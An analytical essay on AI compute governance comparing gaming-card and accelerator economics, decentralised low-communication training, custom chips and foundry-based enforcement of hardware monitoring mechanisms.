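Gaming cards have since become much more expensive. Nvidia's best, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999. Its median price was $4,299 in June 2026, and the cheapest one online cost $5,199 at the start of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. By mid-September, only third-party sellers had any, mostly for $6,500 to $9,500. Newegg, a large American retailer, had the card back in stock on 15 November from $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At the end of November, Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090* on the German site Hardwareluxx reported that prices were falling again.

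Accelerator prices have been much steadier. IntuitionLabs gives $25,000–40,000 for an H100 and $30,000–50,000 for a B200, and says purchase prices held steady through 2026. These are estimates because Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for data-centre chips.

To compare chips that do arithmetic at different levels of precision, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divides by the price. An H100 at $26,000 scores about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

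Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page rates the card at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without the shortcut, the rate is half as high, which at 4 bits per operation is about 6.7 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. The ratings for the B200 and B300 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The GB200 and GB300 combine the same two chips with Nvidia's own central processors.

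| Chip and price | Rated performance per dollar (H100 at $26,000 = 1) |
|---|---|
| GB200, late 2025 | 1.8 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 2.3 |
| B200 at $30,000–50,000 | 1.2–2.0 |
| B300, in an eight-chip server at $300,000–350,000 | 2.0–2.4 |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 5.5 |
| RTX 5090 at $4,299 | 2.6 |
| RTX 5090 at $6,599 | 1.7 |
| RTX 5090 at $9,500 | 1.2 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered more than twice the rated performance per dollar of a GB300. That advantage disappears at about $4,700, and the card's price passed that level in the summer of 2026. At $6,599, the card is still better value than an H100 but clearly worse than a GB300, with a switching overhead of about 28% on chip prices alone. It is also worse value than a B300 at that price, even when the B300's cost includes a complete server.

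Accelerator prices are about to rise too. Nvidia has reportedly told its biggest customers to expect AI server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027 because of memory costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*). A 15% rise would lower the B300 server to about 1.8–2.1 on the same scale, still slightly ahead of the gaming card at its November price.

The gap widens over the life of the hardware. Eight RTX 5090s match the rated speed of one B300. With the earlier assumptions for servers, networking and electricity, the eight cards cost about $107,000 over four years and the B300 about $52,000. Monitoring would have to take 52% of the B300's output before the cards were cheaper for the same output. The cards cost about twice as much as the B300, which is close to the most that Shavit's hypothetical rule-breaker would pay to hide a training run.

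At the launch price of $1,999 per card, the eight-card system would cost about $71,000, and the switching overhead would be 27%. This estimate is sensitive to server and network costs. If an owner spent only $2,000 per card on them, the overhead would fall to about 6%. At the November price, it would still be 44% even with that lower spending.

All of these figures use peak ratings, and Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can vary substantially with the software, network and type of work. The ratings probably overstate how well gaming cards perform in training. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. At $6,599, an RTX 5090 would be worse value than even an H100 if it ran training calculations at half its rated speed.

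### Why frontier developers buy accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $20 billion on GB200s in the first quarter of 2025. The RTX 5090 came out the same quarter and, at its launch price, offered more than three times the GB200's rated performance per dollar. Buyers still chose GB200s partly because spending $20 billion on gaming cards at that price would have required ten million of them, more than anyone could have obtained. Developers who train large models also have practical reasons to prefer accelerators.

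One is memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB and a B300 has 268 GB. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB, so it fits on two B300s but needs sixteen RTX 5090s. Training takes several times more memory. Splitting a model across more chips means they have to exchange more data, and gaming cards are worse at this. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of export controls, points out that Nvidia only lets its data-centre products use a feature that speeds up communication in a cluster.

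Gaming cards also need more electricity for the same rated computing. Eight RTX 5090s draw about 4,600 watts, while a B300 draws about 1,400. A developer limited by a site's grid connection would therefore get less than a third as much rated computing from gaming cards, however cheap they were.

These differences make a small logging overhead unlikely to push a frontier developer towards gaming cards. In the cost model, overhead changes a buyer's decision only when the unconstrained chip's cost falls between G and G ÷ (1 − h). With a 3% overhead, only buyers whose alternative costs up to about 3% more would switch. Buyers with cheaper alternatives should have switched already, and those with more expensive ones will stay. Nobody has measured how many buyers are in that range, but frontier developers choosing between a B300 and gaming cards at late-2026 prices are far outside it. A rival accelerator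 without controls would be more likely to draw them away.

Developers would still care about the overhead because it is expensive. IntuitionLabs cites an index that put the rental price of a B300 at $6.71 an hour on 10 October 2026. At that rate, losing 1% of the output of 100,000 chips would cost about $59 million a year. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a different measure, $10.85 an hour in late November, which would raise the loss to $95 million. A company might spend heavily on lobbying or better software to avoid such a loss without considering gaming cards.

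Smaller users would switch to consumer cards much more readily. A university group whose model fits on one card doesn't need fast links or 268 GB of memory, so monitoring could easily be enough to make it switch. Its own work is far below any training threshold, but its purchases help sustain a legal market in unconstrained chips.

### Could a buyer get enough cards?

Gaming cards rose in price in 2026 largely because huge orders from data-centre operators made memory scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026), Nvidia is reportedly allocating memory according to how much it can earn per gigabyte. A B200 accelerator at $30,000–50,000 brings in roughly $170–280 per gigabyte, while an RTX 5090 at its launch price brought in about $62. The comparison is rough, because the two chips use different kinds of memory and retailers keep part of the gaming card's price, but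 it suggests why Nvidia would prioritise accelerators.

Wccftech (2026) reports that both Nvidia and AMD, its main rival in graphics cards, adjusted the supply of their latest models according to demand and memory capacity. This also affected cheaper models. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. The entry-level RTX 5050 cost 41% more than its official price on average.

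On 8 November, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that neither Lenovo nor HP had a desktop with this top-end card readily available to buy. A week later, Newegg listed 21 models of the card, so an individual could get one, but the listings don't show how many cards Newegg had. Someone who wanted 9,600 of them would probably have to go to distributors, where an order that size would attract attention. Older cards are no easier to find in bulk. Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 40 series, and Tom's Hardware warns that those still on sale are often second-hand or have been used to mine cryptocurrency.

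So U in the cost model isn't fixed. If a rule pushed many AI developers towards gaming cards, they would compete with one another and with gamers, and the price would rise until switching no longer paid. Gaming cards would also compete with accelerators for memory. This is an obstacle to mass switching, but a much weaker one to a single determined developer. At $6,599 each, 9,600 cards would cost about $63 million, before servers and power. A large company or a government could afford that, though it is a lot for a criminal gang.

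The memory shortage may also end before hardware controls are widespread, which on Ansari's schedule would be late 2031 at the earliest. A future gaming card could then sell near its launch price, which would bring the switching point back down. But governed accelerators will also have improved by then, and faster than gaming cards if IAPS is right about the trend.

The licence for Nvidia's driver software, which gaming cards need, also restricts supply by prohibiting the cards' use in data centres. A listed company would hesitate to build a business on breaching a contract with its main supplier, but a developer hiding a forbidden run would have little reason to care. IAPS recommended that Nvidia and other makers also void the warranty and refuse support and updates for gaming cards they suspect are in data centres in countries such as China. That would add to U in the cost model by making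 repairs and maintenance more expensive.

US export rules make some gaming cards harder to get in China. When IAPS wrote its study, high-end cards needed a licence, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could, at its discretion, allow them under an exception because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explains that Nvidia could not sell the full RTX 4090 in China and made a slower version, the 4090D, that met the limits.

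IAPS wanted BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and gaming chips for now, because designers could find ways round any precise technical definition. It also wanted BIS to deny the exception for any future card that was highly suitable for large AI jobs. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) are more optimistic about a technical definition. They explored chip designs that would comply with the rules, and argue that limiting particular architectural features could produce gaming chips that are inherently weak at AI. Together with existing measures, these features predicted a chip's performance on real workloads much more precisely than theoretical computing power alone.

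If that worked, a regulator could make new gaming cards poor substitutes without monitoring their owners. But chip makers would have to accept the design limits, and the rule would not affect cards already in use.

### The forecasts against events

IAPS was right that Chinese buyers were using gaming cards for AI. It cited news reports of Chinese workshops that refit the cards with better memory or reshape them to fit data-centre servers, and of resellers who stockpile them. *Whack-a-Chip* also cites reporting that RTX 3090s and 4090s were running AI workloads in China. These accounts support the study's claim that engineers can deal with the practical problems. But they describe small or moderate jobs and a trade in modified cards, not a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of them.

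The study's price ratios have held up less well. In 2024, a high-end consumer card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU. In November 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090 at Newegg cost about a quarter as much as an H100 at Epoch AI's price, and about a sixth as much as a B200 at $40,000. The RTX 5090 offered 1.7 times the H100's theoretical performance per dollar, compared with the three to six times in the study, and it offered less than the GB300. The study warned that stockpilers might have only partial access to the market, but the memory shortage raised prices for all buyers.

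The performance gap seems to be widening faster than IAPS expected. It forecast that data-centre GPUs would train large models five times as fast as gaming cards by 2035. A B200's rated 4-bit performance is already more than five times that of an RTX 5090, and a B300's is eight times. Much training uses more than 4 bits, so the gap in training speed may be smaller, particularly for the B300, which Nvidia built with 4-bit work in mind.

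The biggest change is that Chinese buyers found ways to get data-centre chips. IAPS had listed smuggling among the factors that would reduce the need for gaming cards. According to Epoch AI, allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China had legally imported or made itself. At three gaming cards per H100, a stockpiler would have needed almost 900,000 cards to match the alleged total. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, describes China's ability to acquire restricted American chips as sustained and adaptive.

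Legal sales of H200s could make gaming cards even less appealing. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that if BIS approved exports up to a cap of 890,000 H200s, China's total computing power would rise by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. At the same three-to-one ratio, those chips would be equivalent to about 2.7 million gaming cards.

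## Can large models be trained on chips with slow connections?

A warehouse of 9,600 gaming cards can perform 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, but to train a single large model, the cards have to work together. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and gaming cards have much slower links than accelerators. Since 2023, researchers have developed training methods that need far less communication, and several companies have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. Their results are the best available evidence on whether slow links would stop a developer who uses unconstrained chips.

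### What the chips send each other

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate a gradient, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. They then update the weights and move on to the next batch. In a conventional run, the chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Developers divide the work in three main ways, and large runs usually combine them:

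- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. After every step the copies average their gradients, so each copy sends about as many numbers as the model has weights.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips. Each chip passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next one, and gradients travel back the other way.
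- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. The chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer before any of them can continue, so this method needs the fastest links.

Shavit compares the H100, an AI accelerator that can exchange 900 GB/s with other chips, with the RTX 4090, a gaming card that can exchange 64 GB/s. Both figures have doubled in the current generation, to 1,800 GB/s for the B200 and 128 GB/s for the RTX 5090, so the accelerator's links are still 14 times as fast. The gaming cards have no dedicated link to other cards, so their traffic has to go through the slot that connects each card to its host computer.

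Links get much slower once data leaves the building:

| Link | Speed |
|---|---|
| Between B200s in one server | 1,800 GB/s |
| Between RTX 5090s in one server | 128 GB/s at most |
| Between servers in a data centre | Up to 400 GB/s per server |
| Between data centres over the internet | 0.06–0.5 GB/s |
| Upload from a typical home | 0.0075 GB/s |

The home connection speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, training a 671-billion-weight model like DeepSeek v3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

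Training over the internet is a much harsher test of slow links than a warehouse full of gaming cards would be. The links inside each server in the warehouse are slow, but the owner can connect the servers with the same network equipment that other data centres use.

### How memory limits the model

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weight, its gradient and the running averages used to set the size of each update. An RTX 5090 with 32 GB can therefore train a model of about 2 billion weights on its own. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 GB, the memory of 36 RTX 5090s or one server with eight B200s.

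A run of 10^25 FLOP would normally produce a larger model than that. A widely used rule of thumb is that developers get the most from their compute by training on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 10^25 FLOP would suit a model with roughly 290 billion weights. One copy would fill about 145 gaming cards, so the warehouse's 9,600 cards could hold 66 copies.

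The cards within each copy could use pipeline parallelism. If the model's activations are 32 KB per token, which is typical for this size, each card would have to send its neighbour about 3 Gb/s to finish training in ninety days. Ordinary office networking equipment can carry that. Slow links also matter less for larger models, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations but quadruples the computation. The cards at the end of a pipeline would still sit idle until the first results reach them.

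A home connection is about 50 times too slow for the same traffic. But Pluralis, a research lab that works on decentralised training, has found a way to compress activations by a factor of up to 100. With pipelines like this, cards with little memory can join a training run from different places without limiting the size of the model.

### Synchronising less often

Data parallelism offers larger savings. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows:

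1. Every worker, which may be a server or a whole cluster, starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The workers share these differences and average them.
5. A second update rule applies the average to the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds.
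6. Every worker takes the new shared model and begins another round.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights while synchronising only once every hundred steps and shrinking each number sent to one byte. Each synchronisation therefore sends 10 GB. Exchanging full gradients at every step, at 4 bytes per weight, would send 40 GB per step, or 4,000 GB over a hundred steps, which is 400 times as much. A hundred steps took about 38 minutes to compute. Over a 500 Mb/s connection, sending 10 GB takes under three minutes, while sending 4,000 GB would take almost 18 hours.

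Later methods also leave out most of the numbers. The system used to train Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, divides the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its place in the block, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146 times smaller. Each worker saves the changes it leaves out and adds them to later rounds, so small changes are eventually sent.

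These savings reduce performance, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that DiLoCo with eight workers performs only as well as a conventional run with 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase in workers caused the same loss, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a conventional run to match its performance. That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested DiLoCo at that scale.

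By the same rule, the 66 groups of cards in the warehouse would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match a conventional run. Adding cards to supply that compute would create more groups and raise the penalty further, so the owner would need about 26,500 cards in total. At $6,599 each, they would cost $175 million instead of $63 million. An owner with every card in one building could avoid much of this extra cost by buying a faster network and synchronising more often, but one who scattered the cards to make them less conspicuous would have to pay most of it.

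DiLoCo also makes every worker wait until the exchange is complete. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* describes losing four of twelve servers at once, which forced the team to return to a saved checkpoint. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require all copies to match exactly after each exchange. In its experiments, chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or somewhat worse.

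### What companies have trained this way

The table compares three decentralised runs with two more conventional ones. The FLOP figures use the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 330 contributors' machines |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | Up to 112 H100s |
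| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | About 160 B200s |
| Marin 535B (conventional) | 23 billion in use per token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | Donated GPUs |
| Llama 3 405B (conventional) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 360% | 16,000 H100s |

The INTELLECT-1 training run lasted 42 days in late 2024 and used servers that thirty contributors supplied from three continents. Without any communication between sites, the chips achieved 43.3% of their theoretical speed. Their speed fell to 41.4% of the theoretical figure when all the servers were in the United States and to about 36% when they were spread around the world. Spreading the servers worldwide therefore reduced the chips' output by about a sixth, somewhat more than the 10–13% reduction from using confidential computing mode when training on B200s.

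Training the model this way didn't make it noticeably worse. Epoch AI puts its capabilities at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained conventionally at around the same time with similar compute.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more impressive training run, which anyone could join. About twenty participants took part at a time, each supplying at least eight B200 chips, and software scored every contribution to reject useless or dishonest work. The chips alternated between 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, called Covenant-72B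 "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

The run probably needed better connections than the paper implies. Lidin and colleagues give the 70-second figure for a download limit of 500 Mb/s per node. Each participant had to download about 2 GB from each of nineteen others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The figures are consistent if the limit applied to each chip, which would give an eight-chip server about 4 Gb/s. With a single 500 Mb/s connection, the chips would have been busy only a little over 60% of the time.

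INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were trained on data-centre accelerators with fast links inside each server. They show that training can work with slow connections between servers, but they provide little evidence about gaming cards, which have slow links even within a server and too little memory to hold a large model. Pluralis-8B is closer to a test of weak hardware because it split the model itself across varied machines connected by the internet, but it used almost 400 times less compute than the 10^25 threshold.

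Even Covenant-72B was far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At full strength, its network performed about 8 × 10^16 useful operations a second, a rate at which reaching the threshold would take four years. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year.

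Decentralised runs had been growing faster, at about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. A twentyfold increase during 2026 would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP, and no known run has come close. In April 2026, after the original team had left the network that trained Covenant-72B, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan to train a model with a trillion weights there. A later model from the network, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has only 10 billion. Another group has trained a model with 100 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, but a larger model doesn't necessarily take more compute to train, because compute also depends on the amount of training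 data.

### Low-communication training on governed chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from big cloud companies that spread one training run over several of their own data centres. The companies do this mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

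Such a run would use data-centre accelerators. If those chips are governed, each one still logs or meters its own work wherever it is. Shavit notes that the snapshot scheme covers runs split between data centres, and Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG devices could probably detect and prevent distributed training.

Networking limits such as RAND's fixed set are much more vulnerable, because they work only if a large run can't use slow links between pods. Covenant-72B's eight-chip servers were in effect small pods, and they trained a 72-billion-weight model over connections of a few gigabits per second. A regulator could set the limit on connections outside the pod far lower, but pods also need those connections for legitimate work, such as loading data and answering customers. Shavit's suggestion of restricting the links between exempt chips has the same weakness.

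### Work that needs less communication

Running a finished model (inference) is much easier on weak hardware than training one. The weights don't change, so there are no gradients to exchange and no running averages to store. The trillion-weight model that takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight would need about 16 TB to train in the common set-up. Customers' requests are also independent, so an operator can run separate copies of the model on groups of chips that never communicate with each other.

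If one copy of a model has to span several machines, the machines exchange only activations. At 32 KB per token, a home upload of 60 Mb/s could pass on more than 200 tokens a second, although the delay between machines would slow each reply. NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Sparks, which are small desktop computers. This seriously limits what hardware controls can do, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it on chips that no regulator monitors. Shavit accepts this limit and focuses on how developers create dangerous models. Policing the use of these models through hardware would require surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

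Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a new task or style and usually takes only a small amount of training. Covenant-72B's developers turned it into a chatbot using 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the number used to create it. If three gaming cards match one H100, 100 gaming cards could do that much arithmetic in under six days. Pluralis also reports fine-tuning open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, over links of about 200 Mb/s. Compressing the data made this more than 40 times as fast as it would have been with uncompressed data.

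Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious users will still be able to use consumer GPUs for small amounts of fine-tuning and inference. They think this would rarely be a significant security threat if flexHEG kept the weights of powerful models from leaking. But that protection doesn't apply to models whose developers choose to publish the weights.

Reinforcement learning demands more of the connections between chips than inference does, but less than other training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a central trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so scattered machines can do it and send back only text. The main burden on the connections is sending updated weights to every machine. A model with 32 billion weights at 2 bytes each is 64 GB, which takes about 17 minutes to send at 500 Mb/s.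 The machines can keep generating attempts with weights that are a few steps old while the new ones arrive.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which machines could join or leave without interrupting the run. According to Epoch AI, the run coordinated more than 800 nodes, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If a developer used governed chips only to update the weights, the chips' meters would count a fifth of the compute. Unconstrained chips are therefore much more practical for reinforcement learning than for training a model from scratch. The company behind INTELLECT-2 nonetheless chose a conventional cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

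### Could scattered chips reach the frontier?

Aarne and Petrie propose exempting consumer GPUs because they think large numbers of home computers are unlikely ever to be able to train models that are very powerful for their time. They conclude that regulators can concentrate on data centres. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects governing AI through computing at all. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Mueller argues that AI is a general function of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, so governing AI as such would mean controlling that whole system. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

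The experiments so far support Aarne and Petrie's conclusion more than their claim about feasibility. Epoch AI thinks existing techniques could probably be combined to train at frontier scale over the internet, though nobody has yet tested them all together. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* also argues that there is no core technical barrier, although Pluralis has an obvious interest in saying so. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is collecting enough chips. Companies that can afford frontier training can also afford an efficient data centre, so they have little reason to train over the internet, and smaller groups are unlikely to gather as much compute this decade.

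Past projects show how large a volunteer network might become. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a hundred days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Folding@home's task was easier than training a model, because its volunteers could work on separate simulations without exchanging updates. It also recruited them publicly, which a developer hiding a forbidden run couldn't do. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, uses about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

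Mueller's account fits inference and fine-tuning, which can run on ordinary computers almost anywhere, but not frontier training. Frontier training still takes many thousands of chips in a few large facilities, which regulators can identify without controlling computing in general. Aarne and Petrie rely on inspections and limits on how many cards any one buyer can accumulate to deal with warehouses of gaming cards, whose owners can buy a proper network.

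The choice of threshold also matters. Aarne and Petrie want governance to follow the frontier, which would keep the largest runs well beyond what scattered chips can do. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives much less protection, because a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could cross it in about seven weeks if its computers could train together efficiently. Raising the threshold would restore the protection, but each increase would exempt models the regulator had previously considered powerful enough to watch.

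## Can buyers obtain custom or foreign-made chips without the controls?

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for governed accelerators because they have little memory and slow links. Rival data-centre accelerators don't have these weaknesses, and a buyer could get them without built-in controls in two ways. A company can design its own chip and pay a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) to produce it. Or a state or firm outside the regime can design and make the chips, as Huawei and its suppliers do in China. Custom chips made by foundries currently supply far more computing power than chips from outside the regime, but they are much easier to regulate.

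### What a custom accelerator costs

Designing a chip used to take years. OpenAI reports that its first accelerator, Jalapeño, developed with the chip company Broadcom, went from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also calls this a "nine-month tape-out". Tape-out is when the designers send the finished plans to the factory, so volume deliveries probably come some months later. The companies disclosed few details, but the chip is about as large as a factory can print in one piece, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Google used to produce a new TPU every two years and has now produced two in one year, according to Peddie (2026) in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*.

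Nine months is half of CNAS's shortest estimate for developing chips with governance mechanisms, so a large company that wanted to avoid those chips could have its own ready first. But fast design also helps regulators, because a company that releases two new chips a year in a product line could add a required mechanism quickly.

These companies don't publish their design costs. Industry estimates for a leading-edge chip generally run to hundreds of millions of dollars, so suppose that the design, the software and the first production run cost $500 million. If a company can make a chip for $25,000 instead of buying an equivalent one from Nvidia for $40,000, it saves $15,000 per chip and recovers the $500 million after about 33,000 chips.

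Avoiding monitoring is a weaker reason to design a chip. Suppose the custom chip matches a B300 in performance and cost, and its only advantage is having no logging overhead. At the earlier lifetime cost of $52,000 per B300, the break-even volumes are as follows.

| Share of output lost to monitoring | Saving per chip | Chips needed to recover $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $530 | 950,000 |
| 3% | $1,600 | 310,000 |
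| 10% | $5,800 | 87,000 |
| 20% | $13,000 | 38,000 |

Only the largest buyers operate at these volumes. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño at gigawatt scale, and a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips that each draw as much as a B300. For a company that size, a 3% overhead would justify a new design. But avoiding Nvidia's prices already gives such companies a much stronger reason to design their own chips, so those chips will exist whether or not governments require monitoring.

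This would be a very poor way for a developer planning one forbidden run to get unconstrained chips. The 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier examples needed 3,200 H100s for ninety days, or about 1,280 chips as fast as a B300. Spreading $500 million over 1,280 chips adds $390,000 to the cost of each. The gaming cards for the same run would cost $63 million in total, and the developer could buy them without a foundry's help.

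### The main programmes in 2026

Google's custom chip program is the largest. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined performance of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. At that rate, a $500 million design cost spread over one year's shipments would add only about $160 per chip.

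Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their own AI chips, called Trainium, Maia and MTIA respectively. *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片！微軟、Google、Meta 全入局，圍攻輝達 AI 霸權*, a 2026 article on the Taiwanese site TechNews, reports that the big technology companies are investing billions of dollars in such chips. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that Nvidia will keep 70–75% of the AI chip market until 2030.

Customers who can't afford to design a chip can increasingly use another company's. Google and Amazon are both expanding the supply of their accelerators, according to the Japanese site クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026). If only Nvidia's chips carried controls, a developer who disliked them could move to Google's TPUs without paying to design a chip. The decision to switch would depend on the price of TPUs and the work of adapting software, and a few per cent of overhead from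 the controls might well be enough to change it.

TPUs would also be a far better substitute than gaming cards for training large models. Google links up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in one system, according to Epoch AI, so a developer wouldn't need the low-communication methods that scattered chips depend on.

### Why the rule should not name a vendor

Based on Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast, a rule that applied only to Nvidia would leave out at least a quarter of the market. Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence has the same limit, because Nvidia can set conditions only for its own customers.

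US export controls already avoid the problem because, as Ansari notes, they define restricted chips by performance thresholds. A mandate for hardware-enabled mechanisms could do the same, requiring an approved mechanism in any accelerator above a set threshold, whether it came from Nvidia, Google or a new chipmaker.

Governments could enforce that mandate at the foundry. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC. Jalapeño does too, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026). A foundry needs the full design to make a chip, so it could refuse any fast accelerator whose design lacked the required circuits. The other companies that make leading-edge chips for outside customers, Samsung and Intel, are based in South Korea and the United States, which makes it hard for a designer to go elsewhere.

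Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips from the factory is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. A few suppliers also provide the chips' memory and the factories' most advanced machines.

A foundry rule would still have gaps. Designers can aim just below a performance threshold, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D. Modern accelerators also combine several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, so if the rule covered only individual dies, a designer could build a fast accelerator from several slow ones. The rule should therefore apply to the finished package too.

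The foundry also has to know who its customer is. In 2024, Huawei got around US controls by buying roughly $500 million of wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into dies) from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. A buyer can therefore deceive even the best-known foundry. A rule about the chip's design would be harder to evade than a rule about the customer, because buying through another company doesn't change the circuits.

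Finally, a foundry can confirm that a chip contains a mechanism, but not that its owner will leave it switched on. To check that the mechanism stays on, the regulator would need to access the owner's firmware checks or register each chip's key before the chip leaves the factory.

Even without a foundry rule, the largest custom chip programmes would be hard to use for secret training. They belong to a few well-known companies with enormous data centres and much to lose in court, and a government can order these companies to report their training runs. The risk grows as they sell more chips to outsiders, because each sale creates another owner to track.

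### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is the main source of AI chips that such a rule would not cover. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for about 80% of China's AI compute production. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own accelerators.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Google's TPU programme produces more than twice as much computing power in a quarter as Huawei does in a year.

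Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory. Accelerators normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI inferred the likely mix of chips from the memory available to Huawei:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly Chinese |
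| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

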